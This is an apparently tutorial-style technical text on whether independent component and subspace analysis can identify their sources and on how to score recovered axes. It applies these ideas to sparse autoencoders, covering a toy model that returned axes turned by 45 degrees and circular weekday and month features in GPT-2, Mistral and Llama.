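The fourth powers of the weights sum to less than 1 unless one weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Mixing therefore moves the kurtosis toward zero, and its absolute value is largest along a single source. In the square, each source has a kurtosis of −1.2. A direction at an angle t from the first axis has a kurtosis of −1.2 × (cos⁴t + sin⁴t), which is −0.6 at 45 degrees.

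Sparse sources give a much stronger signal. A source that is 0 for 98% of the time, and otherwise takes the values a and −a equally often, has an excess kurtosis of 47. A direction halfway between two such sources has an excess kurtosis of 23.5.

This contrast can fail even when the axes are identifiable. If the same kind of source is active exactly a third of the time, its kurtosis is 0. A mixture of several such sources then has zero kurtosis in every direction, although none of them is Gaussian and Comon's theorem still applies. Comon's approximation of the distance from a Gaussian, which Younes (2025) describes in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, adds third-moment terms. These help with skewed sources, but they are also zero here because the source is symmetric. An algorithm built on these moments would therefore return arbitrary axes.

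### Groups of dependent sources

Assuming that every source is independent of the others is often too strong. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006), imagine a party where several groups of people discuss separate topics. People within a group respond to each other, so their voices are dependent, but the groups are independent. ISA searches for such groups, requiring independence between them but allowing any dependence within them.

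Jean-François Cardoso introduced the model in 1998 under the name multidimensional independent component analysis. He illustrated it with heart recordings from a pregnant woman, in which the mother's heartbeat took up two dimensions and the fetus's took up one. In 2000, Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied a version of it to natural images, explicitly modeling the dependence inside each group. Szabó and colleagues note that this restricted the groups to spherically symmetric distributions, which look the same after any rotation. More recent methods that train dictionary atoms in blocks descend from this work.

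After whitening, ISA can recover the groups only up to swapping groups of the same size and rotating the coordinates within each group. The rotations remain undetermined because ISA's only criterion is independence between groups. If the mother's two coordinates are independent of the fetus's signal, then so is any rotated version of them. This is the identity Vz = (VQ)(Qᵀz) again, applied to each group separately.

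Without whitening, the freedom is larger, because any invertible map within a group preserves that group's independence from the others. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, their follow-up on real and complex signals, describe the freedom as invertible maps in general and orthogonal maps for white real data. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), calls the larger freedom "scaling", by analogy with ICA, and adds in a footnote that for a two-dimensional source it can include rotation and shearing.

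The ambiguity is a pure rotation only if the axes are required to be perpendicular and of unit length. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) span the same plane as the ordinary axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (3, 4) has coordinates −1 and 4 along them, because −1 × (1, 0) + 4 × (1, 1) = (3, 4). Under the unwhitened model, this skewed pair is a correct answer. After each vector is scaled to unit length, the pair's matching score is (1 + 0.707)/2 = 0.854, below that of many exact orthonormal bases. To compute principal angles, an evaluator first has to replace the pair with an orthonormal basis of the same plane. If the method whitened the data, the evaluator also has to convert the recovered directions back to the original coordinates, because whitening changes the angles between them.

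### Irreducible groups and uniqueness

As stated so far, ISA has the trivial solution of putting all the sources in one group, since there is then no other group for it to depend on. Early uniqueness results avoided this by fixing the group size in advance, for instance at two. But real data may not consist of independent pairs. Theis points out that an algorithm can then only make its pairs "as independent as possible", so the result depends on the algorithm.

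He solved this by letting the sizes vary but requiring each group to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible change of coordinates splits off a smaller part that is independent of the rest. (Engels and colleagues use the same word for a related property of language-model features.) The filled square is reducible because it splits into two independent uniform sources. The circumference of a circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no change of axes removes this dependence.

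Theis then stated the uniqueness theorem. If the data have finite covariance and contain no independent Gaussian part, the split into irreducible groups is unique, except for the order of groups of equal size and an invertible map inside each. If there are Gaussian sources, they form one pool, which is unique as a subspace but allows any invertible map inside it. He only sketched the proof. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) also gives a sketch, and illustrates the result on a toy example. Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, proved uniqueness for any data with finite covariance and built an algorithm on the proof. The data therefore determine how many dimensions each group has, so an ISA method that splits an irreducible plane into two supposedly independent lines has made a mistake.

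Under this definition, sparsity can make a reducible plane irreducible. Suppose a plane contains two independent Gaussian coordinates that are always active. The plane is reducible, although nobody can tell which two axes the builder used. Now suppose a switch turns both coordinates on together 2% of the time and leaves them at zero otherwise. They are now dependent, because one is zero exactly when the other is. If they were independent, both would be zero 0.98 × 0.98 = 96% of the time instead of 98%. Every other pair of axes has the same mismatch, so the plane is irreducible. The same argument works for almost any planted plane that a single switch turns on and off, provided its active points rarely lie on any single line through the origin.

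These theorems don't transfer directly to SAE benchmarks. The ISA results assume an invertible change of coordinates, whereas SynthSAEBench has far more directions than dimensions. For single directions, part of the theory still holds in superposition. Forré includes a theorem, dating back to work from the 1970s, for the case of more sources than dimensions. If the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, two ways of writing the same data, each with no parallel directions, must use the same directions up to order and scale. But knowing the directions isn't enough to work out the sources behind each sample, because A has no inverse. The correlated features in SynthSAEBench also violate the independence assumption. For planted planes in superposition, the ISA theorems are therefore a guide to which ambiguities to expect, but they don't prove that a method can find the planes.

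### Finding the groups with one-dimensional ICA

A direct search for independent groups is expensive, because it requires estimates of dependence in several dimensions. Cardoso noticed a shortcut: run ordinary ICA as if every source were one-dimensional, then sort the outputs into groups that depend on each other. This seems wrong at first, since the sources violate ICA's assumption. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* (2007), explain the idea with a decomposition:

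dependence between groups = dependence among all coordinates − dependence within groups

ICA minimizes the first term on the right. The grouping step then keeps the coordinates fixed and puts dependent ones together, which makes the subtracted term large. Optimizing the terms one at a time need not minimize their difference, so the shortcut needs a justification.

Szabó and colleagues supplied one for certain sources. Their argument uses entropy, written H, which measures how spread out a distribution is. On white data, minimizing the dependence among the coordinates is the same as minimizing the sum of their entropies. The theorem requires that the coordinates u₁, …, u_d of each group satisfy

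H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

for all weights whose squares sum to 1. In other words, no direction inside the group may have a lower entropy than the weighted average of the entropies along the axes.

The proof starts from an arbitrary rotation W of the true sources, y = Ws. Each output yᵢ is a sum of contributions from the different groups. These contributions are independent, and independent variables always satisfy the inequality above. Inside each group, the inequality holds by assumption. Combining the two shows that H(yᵢ) is at least the sum of Wᵢⱼ²H(sⱼ) over all the source coordinates j. The last step is to add up the outputs. The squares in each column of W sum to 1, the same property that gave the lower bound of 1/√d on the matching score, so each source coordinate receives a total weight of 1:

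H(y₁) + … + H(y_D) ≥ H(s₁) + … + H(s_D)

No rotation has lower total entropy than the true coordinates, so they are among the best solutions that ICA can find, and the only remaining step is to group them. The theorem allows other rotations to do equally well, however. For example, Gaussian groups satisfy the condition, but every rotation of them has the same total entropy, including rotations that mix the groups.

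Spherically symmetric groups meet the condition with equality, because their distribution has the same entropy along every direction. In two dimensions, symmetry under a 90-degree rotation is enough. The direction perpendicular to the lowest-entropy direction then has the same entropy, and the two can serve as the axes. The result from Szabó and colleagues requires only one suitable pair of axes, which can differ from the original pair because ISA doesn't determine the rotation inside a group. Twelve equal clusters spaced evenly around a circle have this 90-degree symmetry, because a quarter turn moves each cluster three places along. Seven clusters don't have it, so the result doesn't cover them, although ICA may still work on them. Póczos and colleagues report that many algorithms use the shortcut successfully, but that nobody had proved it for general sources.

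*Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) describes a way to do the grouping step without trying every possible grouping or knowing the size of each group in advance. Póczos and colleagues estimate the dependence between each pair of outputs and look for clusters in the resulting network. Ordinary correlation cannot detect this dependence, because the outputs of ICA on white data are all uncorrelated.

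A common alternative is to correlate the squares of the outputs, but this can fail too. For a feature that is active with probability p and then spread evenly around a circle, the correlation between the squares of its two coordinates is (1 − 2p)/(3 − 2p). This is about 0.33 when the feature is rarely active and −1 when it is always active, but it is 0 when the feature is active half the time. Better measures of pairwise dependence solve that problem, but not all dependence is pairwise. Suppose two coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random, and a third is their product. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. This isn't a problem in ordinary ICA because, as Younes notes, outputs that are independent in pairs are mutually independent if the ICA model holds.

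Theis tested the shortcut on planted groups, using JADE, an ICA algorithm based on fourth-order statistics, with an added grouping step. The ten-dimensional data consisted of one single source, three planes and one three-dimensional group. The points in each plane traced a letter of the alphabet, and those in the three-dimensional group filled a solid shape. From 10,000 samples, the algorithm recovered every group except one plane, which it reported as two separate lines. Theis also found the method sensitive to the threshold for deciding when two outputs are dependent. After he used his knowledge of the planted groups to join the two lines, all the sources matched the originals except for their order and transformations such as rotation, which left the letters recognizable but no longer upright.

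### Scoring by blocks

Researchers in this field faced the scoring problem well before SAEs existed. To score an ICA method on planted data, they multiply the recovered unmixing matrix W by the true mixing matrix A. If the method recovers the sources up to order and scale, G = WA has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. The Amari error measures how far G is from this pattern. For each row, it divides the sum of the absolute entries by the largest one and subtracts 1, then does the same for each column and adds up the results. The normalized form divides this total by 2n(n − 1) for n sources, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score.

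Theis ran three ICA algorithms 100 times each on a mixture of one irreducible plane and one line. Judged by the Amari error, none of them reconstructed the mixing matrix in any run. But two of them, JADE and Extended Infomax, had found the plane and the line, which is a correct answer under ISA. Most of their error came from the choice of axes within the plane, which ISA does not determine.

If a method recovers the plane and the line exactly but turns the axes in the plane by 45 degrees, G has four entries of size 0.707 in one corner and a 1 in the opposite corner. The two rows and two columns that belong to the plane each contribute 1, so the normalized error is 4/12 = 0.333.

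The solution is to compare G with a block permutation matrix, which has one non-zero block, rather than one non-zero entry, in each row and column of blocks. Póczos and colleagues planted ten groups of two to five dimensions each, 30 dimensions in total, and displayed G as a grid of squares to show that it had this form. The block Amari index measures how far G is from this form. The usual version sums the absolute values of the entries in each block, then applies the Amari formula to the matrix of sums. For the exact plane and line, the off-diagonal blocks are zero, so the index is 0 for any choice of axes within the plane.

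When recovery is imperfect, this index does depend on the axes. For example, if there are two planted planes and a method rotates one axis of the first and one axis of the second into each other by 20 degrees, the index is 0.176. Turning the axes used to describe the first planted plane and its recovered partner by 45 degrees leaves all the planes unchanged but raises the index to 0.246, because a sum of absolute values changes under rotation. The square root of the sum of squares doesn't change, and using it in place of the absolute sum gives an index of 0.249 for both choices of axes. For orthonormal bases, the sum of squares in a block is also the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles, so this version uses the same information as the projector overlap.

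### Equal spread and full symmetry

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common way to choose axes for a cloud of points. It returns the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, starting with the direction of greatest variance. If points in a plane have variances of 4 and 1 along two perpendicular, uncorrelated axes, PCA finds those axes. If both variances are 2, the covariance matrix has equal eigenvalues, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector and PCA has no basis for choosing between them.

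In practice, PCA still returns two definite-looking axes, because a finite sample is never perfectly isotropic. When the variances are exactly equal, these axes depend entirely on sampling noise, so more data doesn't help. Nearly equal variances also make the axes hard to estimate. For Gaussian data with variances of 1.1 and 1, the typical error in the angle of the first axis is about 19 degrees with 1,000 samples and still about 2 degrees with 100,000.

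Equal variances do not imply that the data have no axes. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, describe ICA as a variant of PCA in which the stronger condition of independence removes "the rotational invariance of PCA". The square is an example. It has the same variance in every direction, but its kurtosis varies, so ICA can find the axes that PCA can't. A spherically symmetric group is different, because all its statistics are the same in every direction, not just the variance. Here are several distributions with equal variance in all directions:

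| Distribution in the plane | Kurtosis along an axis | Kurtosis at 45 degrees | Do the data fix any directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled square | −1.2 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Two independent sparse sources, each active 2% of the time | 47 | 23.5 | Yes |
| Five points evenly spaced on a circle | −1.5 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Evenly filled circle | −1.5 | −1.5 | No |
| Evenly filled circle, active 2% of the time | 72 | 72 | No |
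| Round Gaussian | 0 | 0 | No |

The circle that is active 2% of the time is far from Gaussian, and equally so in every direction. Kurtosis is therefore evidence of a preferred axis when it changes with direction, not when it is high. But a constant kurtosis doesn't prove that the distribution is symmetric. The five points match the full circle's second, third and fourth moments in every direction and first differ from it in the fifth. They have preferred directions, from the center to each point, although no two of these are perpendicular.

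An elongated Gaussian plane falls between these cases. PCA can find its long axis, but the axes are undetermined under the ISA theorem because the sources can be rescaled. Whitening turns the ellipse into a circle, which removes the difference in variance that PCA uses. Whoever plants such a plane therefore has to specify whether the axis lengths are part of the ground truth.

### Three ways to get turned axes

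Suppose a method finds the right plane, but its axes are rotated 45 degrees from the planted ones, so its matching score is 0.707. If the distribution in the plane is rotationally symmetric, like the evenly filled circle, no method could have found the planted axes except by luck, so the score should ignore the rotation.

The data may also fix axes that the method's objective doesn't depend on. This happens when PCA is applied to the square, and when ISA is applied to a letter of the alphabet. A reader could turn the letter upright from its shape, but independence between groups is the same at every angle. The method still finds the plane, so a subspace score is a fair measure of what it was designed to do. A second method could recover the axes, for instance by running ICA on the coordinates within the square. Missing the axes matters to someone who wants to interpret the atoms one at a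 time, but not to someone who needs only the plane.

Finally, a method may return the wrong axes even when its objective depends on them. For example, an algorithm designed for sparse sources might maximize kurtosis rather than its absolute value. On the square, kurtosis is −1.2 along the sides and −0.6 along the diagonals, so this algorithm returns the diagonals however much data it has. Practical ICA algorithms rely on similar assumptions about the shape of the sources. For one widely used algorithm, Forré derives how wrong the assumption can be before the correct axes stop being a stable solution. A search can also fail to converge. In these cases the method should lose points, and a subspace score would hide the error.

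When a method returns axes that differ from the planted ones, an evaluator can usually find the cause by computing the method's objective at both sets of axes. If the planted axes score better, the search failed. If they score worse, the objective's optimum is not at the planted axes. If the objective has the same value at every rotation of the plane, it cannot determine the axes, and the evaluator then has to check whether the planted distribution itself changes when the plane is rotated.

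## A toy model whose autoencoder returned axes turned by 45 degrees

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a network with a two-dimensional hidden layer. In most runs the SAEs covered the plane but returned axes turned by about 45 degrees from the planted ones. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong, where some commenters doubted that this was a failure.

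### Colors, shapes and their combinations

The experiment tested an argument made a few weeks earlier in Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024). Suppose a language model has one feature for the word "the" and another for mathematical prose, and the two often occur together. An SAE with one atom for each needs two active atoms for every "the" in a mathematical text. An SAE with an atom for the combination needs only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Till worried that such atoms would also take dictionary space from rarer features.

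Anders and colleagues took their data from an example about colored shapes. In the simplest version, every sample has one of two colors (say red or blue) and one of two shapes (circle or triangle), each with a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the strengths of these four features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all four, with any negative output set to zero. It learned to put red and blue in opposite directions, and circle and triangle in opposite directions at right angles to the first pair. Opposite directions work well for features that never occur together, because a red sample makes the output for blue negative, and that output is then set to zero. If red is east on a map, blue west, circle north and triangle south, a red circle lies somewhere in the northeast.

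The SAEs received only positions on this map as input. They had four atoms and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Anders and colleagues tried five learning rates and five penalty strengths, with five runs for each setting.

In the first version of the data, the color and the shape in a sample always had the same strength, so every point lay on one of the two diagonals. The SAEs mostly returned directions off the planted axes, and only one of the five runs shown in detail found even a single planted direction. In the second version, the two strengths were independent, and the points filled a square evenly. The SAEs almost always returned the diagonals. A few runs found the planted directions, but other runs with the same settings found the diagonals and reached a lower loss.

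Finally, they let 75% of the samples contain a single feature, either a color or a shape. More SAEs found the planted directions, but many still did not, and success showed no clear trend with learning rate or penalty strength.

### What a corner costs

One commenter traced the preference for diagonals to the sparsity penalty. The arithmetic is simplest if all strengths equal 1. The data are then four equally likely corners, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

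An SAE with atoms along the planted axes writes the corner (1, 1) as 1 × east + 1 × north, so its coefficients sum to 2. An SAE with atoms along the diagonals has an atom (0.707, 0.707) pointing at the corner, and uses only that atom, with a coefficient of √2, or 1.414. Both reconstructions are exact, so the losses differ only in the penalty, which is 29% lower for the diagonals. For axes turned by an angle t of up to 45 degrees, the coefficients sum to 2 cos t, so the planted axes have the largest penalty of any rotation.

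For the evenly filled square, rotating to the diagonals reduces the L1 penalty by less. The average penalty falls steadily from 1 along the planted axes to 0.943 along the diagonals. It is therefore odd that the SAEs found the diagonals more reliably in the filled square than in the data where every point lay on a diagonal. Anders and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and had no explanation for it.

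The commenter also mistakenly called the diagonals the principal components of the data. In both versions the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the variance is the same in every direction and PCA does not single out the diagonals. The argument about the loss does not depend on this claim.

*On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) gives a similar example, in which each signal is the sum of two randomly chosen perpendicular atoms with coefficients of 1 or −1. If a basis is scored by how well its single best atom matches each signal, the planted basis isn't even a local optimum, because tilting one atom toward another improves the average match. Recovering the planted basis under that criterion requires coefficients that decay, so that one atom contributes more to each signal than the other.

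Till had suggested fixing this by penalizing the cosines between atoms. Anders and colleagues tried two forms of the penalty, and neither helped. The penalty depends only on the angles between atoms, which don't change when all the atoms rotate together. When the penalty used absolute cosines, some runs got worse because two atoms collapsed onto one direction, which is penalized no more than pointing in opposite directions.

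Later remedies have the same limitation in this plane. *MetaSAEs* (2026) compares OrtSAE, which penalizes atoms with high cosines, with the MetaSAE method, which penalizes atoms that a few other directions can reconstruct. Each diagonal is a sum of two planted directions, and each planted direction is a scaled sum of two diagonals, so neither penalty distinguishes the planted directions from the diagonals. Both might still break up combinations in a larger dictionary that contains "red", "circle" and "red circle".

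### Single features and failed searches

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains intuitively that sparsity picks out the planted axes when samples tend to activate one coordinate at a time, because most rotations then make the code less sparse. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019) formalize this in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in $\ell_1$-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* for dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. Their condition requires, among other things, that each planted coefficient be exactly zero in some samples. Every sample in the color-and-shape data has a color, so the east–west and north–south coordinates are each almost never zero.

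Samples with a single feature supply the missing zeros. A red sample without a shape costs 1 per unit of strength along the planted axes and 1.414 along the diagonals. The average costs for the three data sets are as follows, assuming that the network still arranges its features in a cross when single features are common:

| Training data | Cost along planted axes | Cost along diagonals | Directions the SAEs found |
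|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equal strengths | 1.000 | 0.707 | Mostly off the planted axes, few exactly diagonal |
| Pairs with independent strengths | 1.000 | 0.943 | Diagonals in almost every run |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs with independent strengths | 0.625 | 0.766 | Planted directions in some runs only |

The planted axes have a lower loss than the diagonals once single-feature samples make up more than about 22% of the data if strengths are independent, or about 59% if they are equal. Below the threshold, an optimizer can still get stuck at the planted axes. For example, when strengths are equal and half the samples have a single feature, the loss is 0.750 at the planted axes and 0.707 at the diagonals, but any small rotation away from the planted axes raises the loss. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the planted dictionary is a local minimum but not the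 global one.

The penalty therefore explains the first two rows of the table but not the third. Anders and colleagues attributed all the results to the penalty, but at 75% the penalty is much lower on the planted axes, so an SAE that missed them had not minimized its objective. Till made a related point in the comments about the first data set, where the best possible SAE would have atoms exactly on the diagonals, but very few trained SAEs came close. He suspected that such a small network easily gets stuck in a local minimum.

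Poor optimization may also affect larger networks. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features, where one feature occurs only together with another. The exact minimum of the sparse-coding objective is known to merge two such features, but none of the 200 SAEs merged them, and none recovered the full planted dictionary either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine was only 0.5–0.7 and the codes were about ten times denser than the planted ones.

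### The data did contain the planted axes

Another commenter defended the SAEs on different grounds. He argued that the plane has infinitely many perpendicular bases and nothing in the training data indicates which one the builder chose, so an SAE that returns any of them has succeeded. He suggested a scatter plot of the training data to confirm that no basis stands out.

A scatter plot of the second data set shows a square with sides parallel to the planted axes. The two coordinates are independent and not Gaussian, so by Comon's theorem the data determine those axes. If the points evenly filled a circle instead, the data would not determine the axes, because a circle looks the same after any rotation.

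The fourth moment, which served as a contrast for ICA, also distinguishes the planted axes. Along a planted axis, each of the four corners has a coordinate of 1 or −1, so the average fourth power is 1. Along a diagonal, two corners have a coordinate of 0 and the other two have √2 or −√2, whose fourth power is 4, so the average is 2. For axes turned by an angle t from the planted ones, the fourth moment is 1 + sin²(2t). The variance is 1 in every direction, so the excess kurtosis is −2 along the planted axes and −1 along the diagonals. Forré shows that −2 is the lowest value any distribution can have. An ICA algorithm that maximizes the absolute kurtosis would therefore return the planted axes.

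ICA and the SAE return different axes because ICA optimizes for independence and the SAE for sparsity. Along the planted axes, the two coordinates are independent coin flips, and neither is ever zero. Along the diagonals, exactly one coordinate is non-zero at a time, which is as sparse as a code can be, but the coordinates are strongly dependent, since a zero in one rules out a zero in the other. When planted features are independent and mostly zero, the independent axes are also the sparse ones, so both methods return the same axes.

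An ICA algorithm designed for sparse sources can make the same mistake as the SAE. For a standard family of learning rules, Forré assigns each source a stability number, and the true axes are a stable solution only if the product of the numbers for every pair of sources exceeds 1. For a uniform source, the number is 0.762 under the usual rule for sparse sources and 1.273 under the rule for flat ones. The filled square has two uniform sources, so the products are 0.58 and 1.62. The sparse rule therefore drifts away from the planted axes even when it starts close to them. Forré also constructs two non-Gaussian sources for which the algorithm can converge to a solution rotated by 45 degrees even when it uses their exact densities.

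The first data set is weaker evidence than the filled square. In it, color and shape always have the same strength, so they are not independent along the planted axes, and ICA's assumptions fail. The lead author, Evan Anders, conceded in the comments that the true features of those data were not the ones he had intended.

On the filled square, the matching score of 0.707 for the diagonals reflects a real difference between the planted and recovered directions. A subspace score would be 1 despite this difference. It would be almost useless here because the plane is the network's entire hidden layer, and any two atoms that aren't parallel span it.

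### The case for the diagonals

If the corners are the meaningful states, the diagonals are a reasonable answer. "Red circle" may be a unit in its own right, just as a stop sign is more than redness and eight corners. The planted description in terms of colors and shapes would then be only one of several. In *Distributed Representations*, the note from which Anders and colleagues took their example, Olah (2023) explains that a network can have one neuron for each combination of color and shape, or separate neurons for colors and shapes, with one of each activated to represent an object. He regards these as two different sets of features for the same objects.

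Neurons for combinations let a later neuron respond to exactly the black circles and white triangles, by adding up the neurons for those two combinations. With separate neurons for color and shape, no weighted sum can do this, because any weight that raises the total for black circles also raises it for black triangles or white circles. However, combinations require more neurons as the number of colors and shapes grows. Two colors and two shapes need four neurons under either scheme, but ten colors and ten shapes need 20 neurons for the separate features and 100 for the combinations.

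Anders and colleagues acknowledged that the two-by-two case is special. With more colors and shapes, each combination becomes rare compared with its parts, so they expected SAEs to recover the separate features again, except perhaps when two features almost always occur together. Anders also doubted that combinations would be as harmless in a language model as in the toy model, where half the sum of two neighboring corners gives back a planted direction. If an SAE learned separate features for "the" in different contexts, he did not know how a researcher would recover a single feature for "the". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists learning "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle" among the characteristic failures of SAEs.

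The rest of the network can provide evidence that the activations alone do not. This toy model computes its output for "red" from the dot product of the hidden activation with the planted direction for red, and does the same for the other three features. The network therefore uses the planted axes, which counts against the diagonals here. In a network with the same square of activations but a next layer that responded only to red circles, the evidence would favor the diagonals.

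## Days and months as circles in language models

In the toy model, the data determined a pair of axes. The best-known multidimensional features in real language models are circles of weekdays and months, but for these the data contain almost no information about axes. The example comes from a paper that Engels and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

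### Features that no rotation can split

Any two features that are often active together will fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to recognize a feature that really requires two dimensions. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of those numbers splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

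- The feature is separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture: its distribution consists of two parts that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero.

Latitude and longitude might be separable. A dog's breed might be a mixture, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A Gaussian is always separable, because a rotation can make its coordinates uncorrelated.

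These distributions cover only the inputs on which the feature is active. In independent subspace analysis, by contrast, a Gaussian plane is irreducible if its two coordinates turn on and off together.

Real activations never meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

separability index S = minimum over rotations of I(a; b)

mixture index M = maximum over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε × root mean square of (v·f + c))

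Here I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits one coordinate gives about the other. A low S means the feature nearly splits into independent parts. M is the largest share of active points f that fit inside a narrow band around some straight line. With ε = 0.1, the value they use, the band extends on either side of the line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from it. A high M suggests a mixture, so an irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

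To compute S in a plane, they try 1,000 angles. At each one, they sort the points into a 40 by 40 grid and estimate the mutual information from the counts. For M, they find the best band by gradient descent on its direction and position.

Both searches cover every direction, so the result doesn't depend on the starting basis. Starting from the coordinates Qᵀz instead of z gives the same minimum and maximum, apart from small grid errors. The indices therefore measure a property of the plane and the points in it. The angle that minimizes the mutual information is a by-product, and several angles can give the same minimum.

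### Finding the circles with an SAE

The search for such features starts with an ordinary SAE. Engels and colleagues expect a large SAE to cover an irreducible plane with many atoms pointing in different directions within it, because the sparsity penalty is lower for this arrangement than for just two atoms that span the plane. Neighboring atoms have high cosine similarity, which makes it possible to find the whole group.

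They first checked this on planted circles. An SAE with two atoms, trained on a single evenly filled circle, used both atoms on every point and had a sparsity loss of 1.93. With ten atoms, the loss fell to 1.27 in one run and 1.28 in another, and the atoms spread out around the circle. In that case, they write, there is "no natural/canonical choice of feature directions". Next they planted two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 atoms. Nearly every atom in use lay in one of the two planes, and clustering the atoms by angle separated the planes exactly.

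On a language model, the method has three steps:

1. Group the SAE's atoms by their cosines with each other.
2. For each group, run many activations through the SAE with all other atoms set to zero, and keep the reconstructions in which at least one atom of the group is active.
3. Project these reconstructions onto pairs of neighboring principal components (first and second, second and third, and so on), compute S and M in each plane, and average them.

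The third step does depend on a choice of axes. Rotating within each plane doesn't change S or M, but PCA determines the planes. If a circle had the same variance as some other direction in the group, PCA could return planes that cut across the circle. Engels and colleagues call the average a tractable approximation of their definition.

They applied the method to layer 7 of GPT-2-small, dividing the roughly 25,000 atoms of an existing SAE into 1,000 groups. They inspected about 500 groups by eye and found three striking ones, in which the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. The circles for days and months appear in the second and third principal components, and the circle for years appears in the third and fourth. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active. Stronger activations lie farther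 from the center, so the overall shape is closer to a cone than to a circle.

When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 groups by S × (1 − M), days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They had already picked out these groups by eye, so the ranking is a check on the indices rather than an independent discovery. The ranking also depends on how they combined the two indices. When they ranked the groups by each index separately and used the worse of the two positions, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

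In its best plane, the weekday group has an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475. Seven exact, equally common points evenly spaced on a circle would have an S of 1.95 bits. Their M would be 2/7, or 0.29, because a narrow band can hold at most two of them. The real group looks more reducible than this ideal heptagon. The cone shape is a likely reason. Weakly active points lie near the tip whatever the day, so a narrow band through the tip contains many of them.

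For Mistral 7B, a larger model, Engels and colleagues trained their own SAE with 65,536 atoms on layer 8. Their first clustering method was too slow at this size, so they linked each atom to its two nearest neighbors, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting groups. Days and months again formed circles, with a cluster for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They found no other clearly interpretable irreducible features, and they don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or exist but the clustering missed them.

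### Arithmetic with days and months

A circle in a plot may be irrelevant to what a model computes. To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", one for every combination of a starting point and a duration of up to one full cycle. The numbers of correct answers were:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
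|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 also has the circles but did about as well as random guessing, which would average 7 and 12 correct answers, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic. The two larger models did poorly on the same problems written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

The main experiment tests whether the model uses the circle by changing a day's position on it. Engels and colleagues take the activations at the token for the starting day, reduce them to five principal components, and fit a linear map (a "probe") from these to each day's place on a unit circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set the activation's position on the circle to Thursday's and replace everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. If the model relies on the circle, it should then answer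 as if the starting day were Thursday.

They measure the effect in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. They subtract the logit of the new answer from the logit of the old one, so a negative difference means that the new answer now scores higher. In early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, editing only the circle worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the first five principal components.

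The plane found by clustering SAE atoms also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average logit difference was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted directly to the arithmetic prompts. When Engels and colleagues applied the layer-8 probes for both planes at layer 6, the directly fitted one no longer had any effect (0.029), while the SAE-based one reached −2.32. They take this as a hint that the SAE had found a more robust feature.

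These results don't depend on the choice of axes within the plane. The probe needs a label for each day, and Engels and colleagues put Monday at angle 0. If they had put Sunday there instead, the fitted map would have rotated by one seventh of a circle. Converting the new position back into an activation would have undone that rotation, so the edited activation would have been the same. They also tried positions at many angles and at distances from 0 to 2 from the center, and concluded that Mistral 7B encodes the day in the angle.

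Later work complicates the claim that models do arithmetic on the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 92% of their weekday questions and 82% of their month questions correctly for durations of up to one cycle. The circle was present at the token for the starting day or month. But at the last token of the prompt, where the model combines the start with the duration, it added ordinary numbers. For six months after August, it added 6 to 8 to get 14, which later layers converted to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of an activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. A circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the addition.

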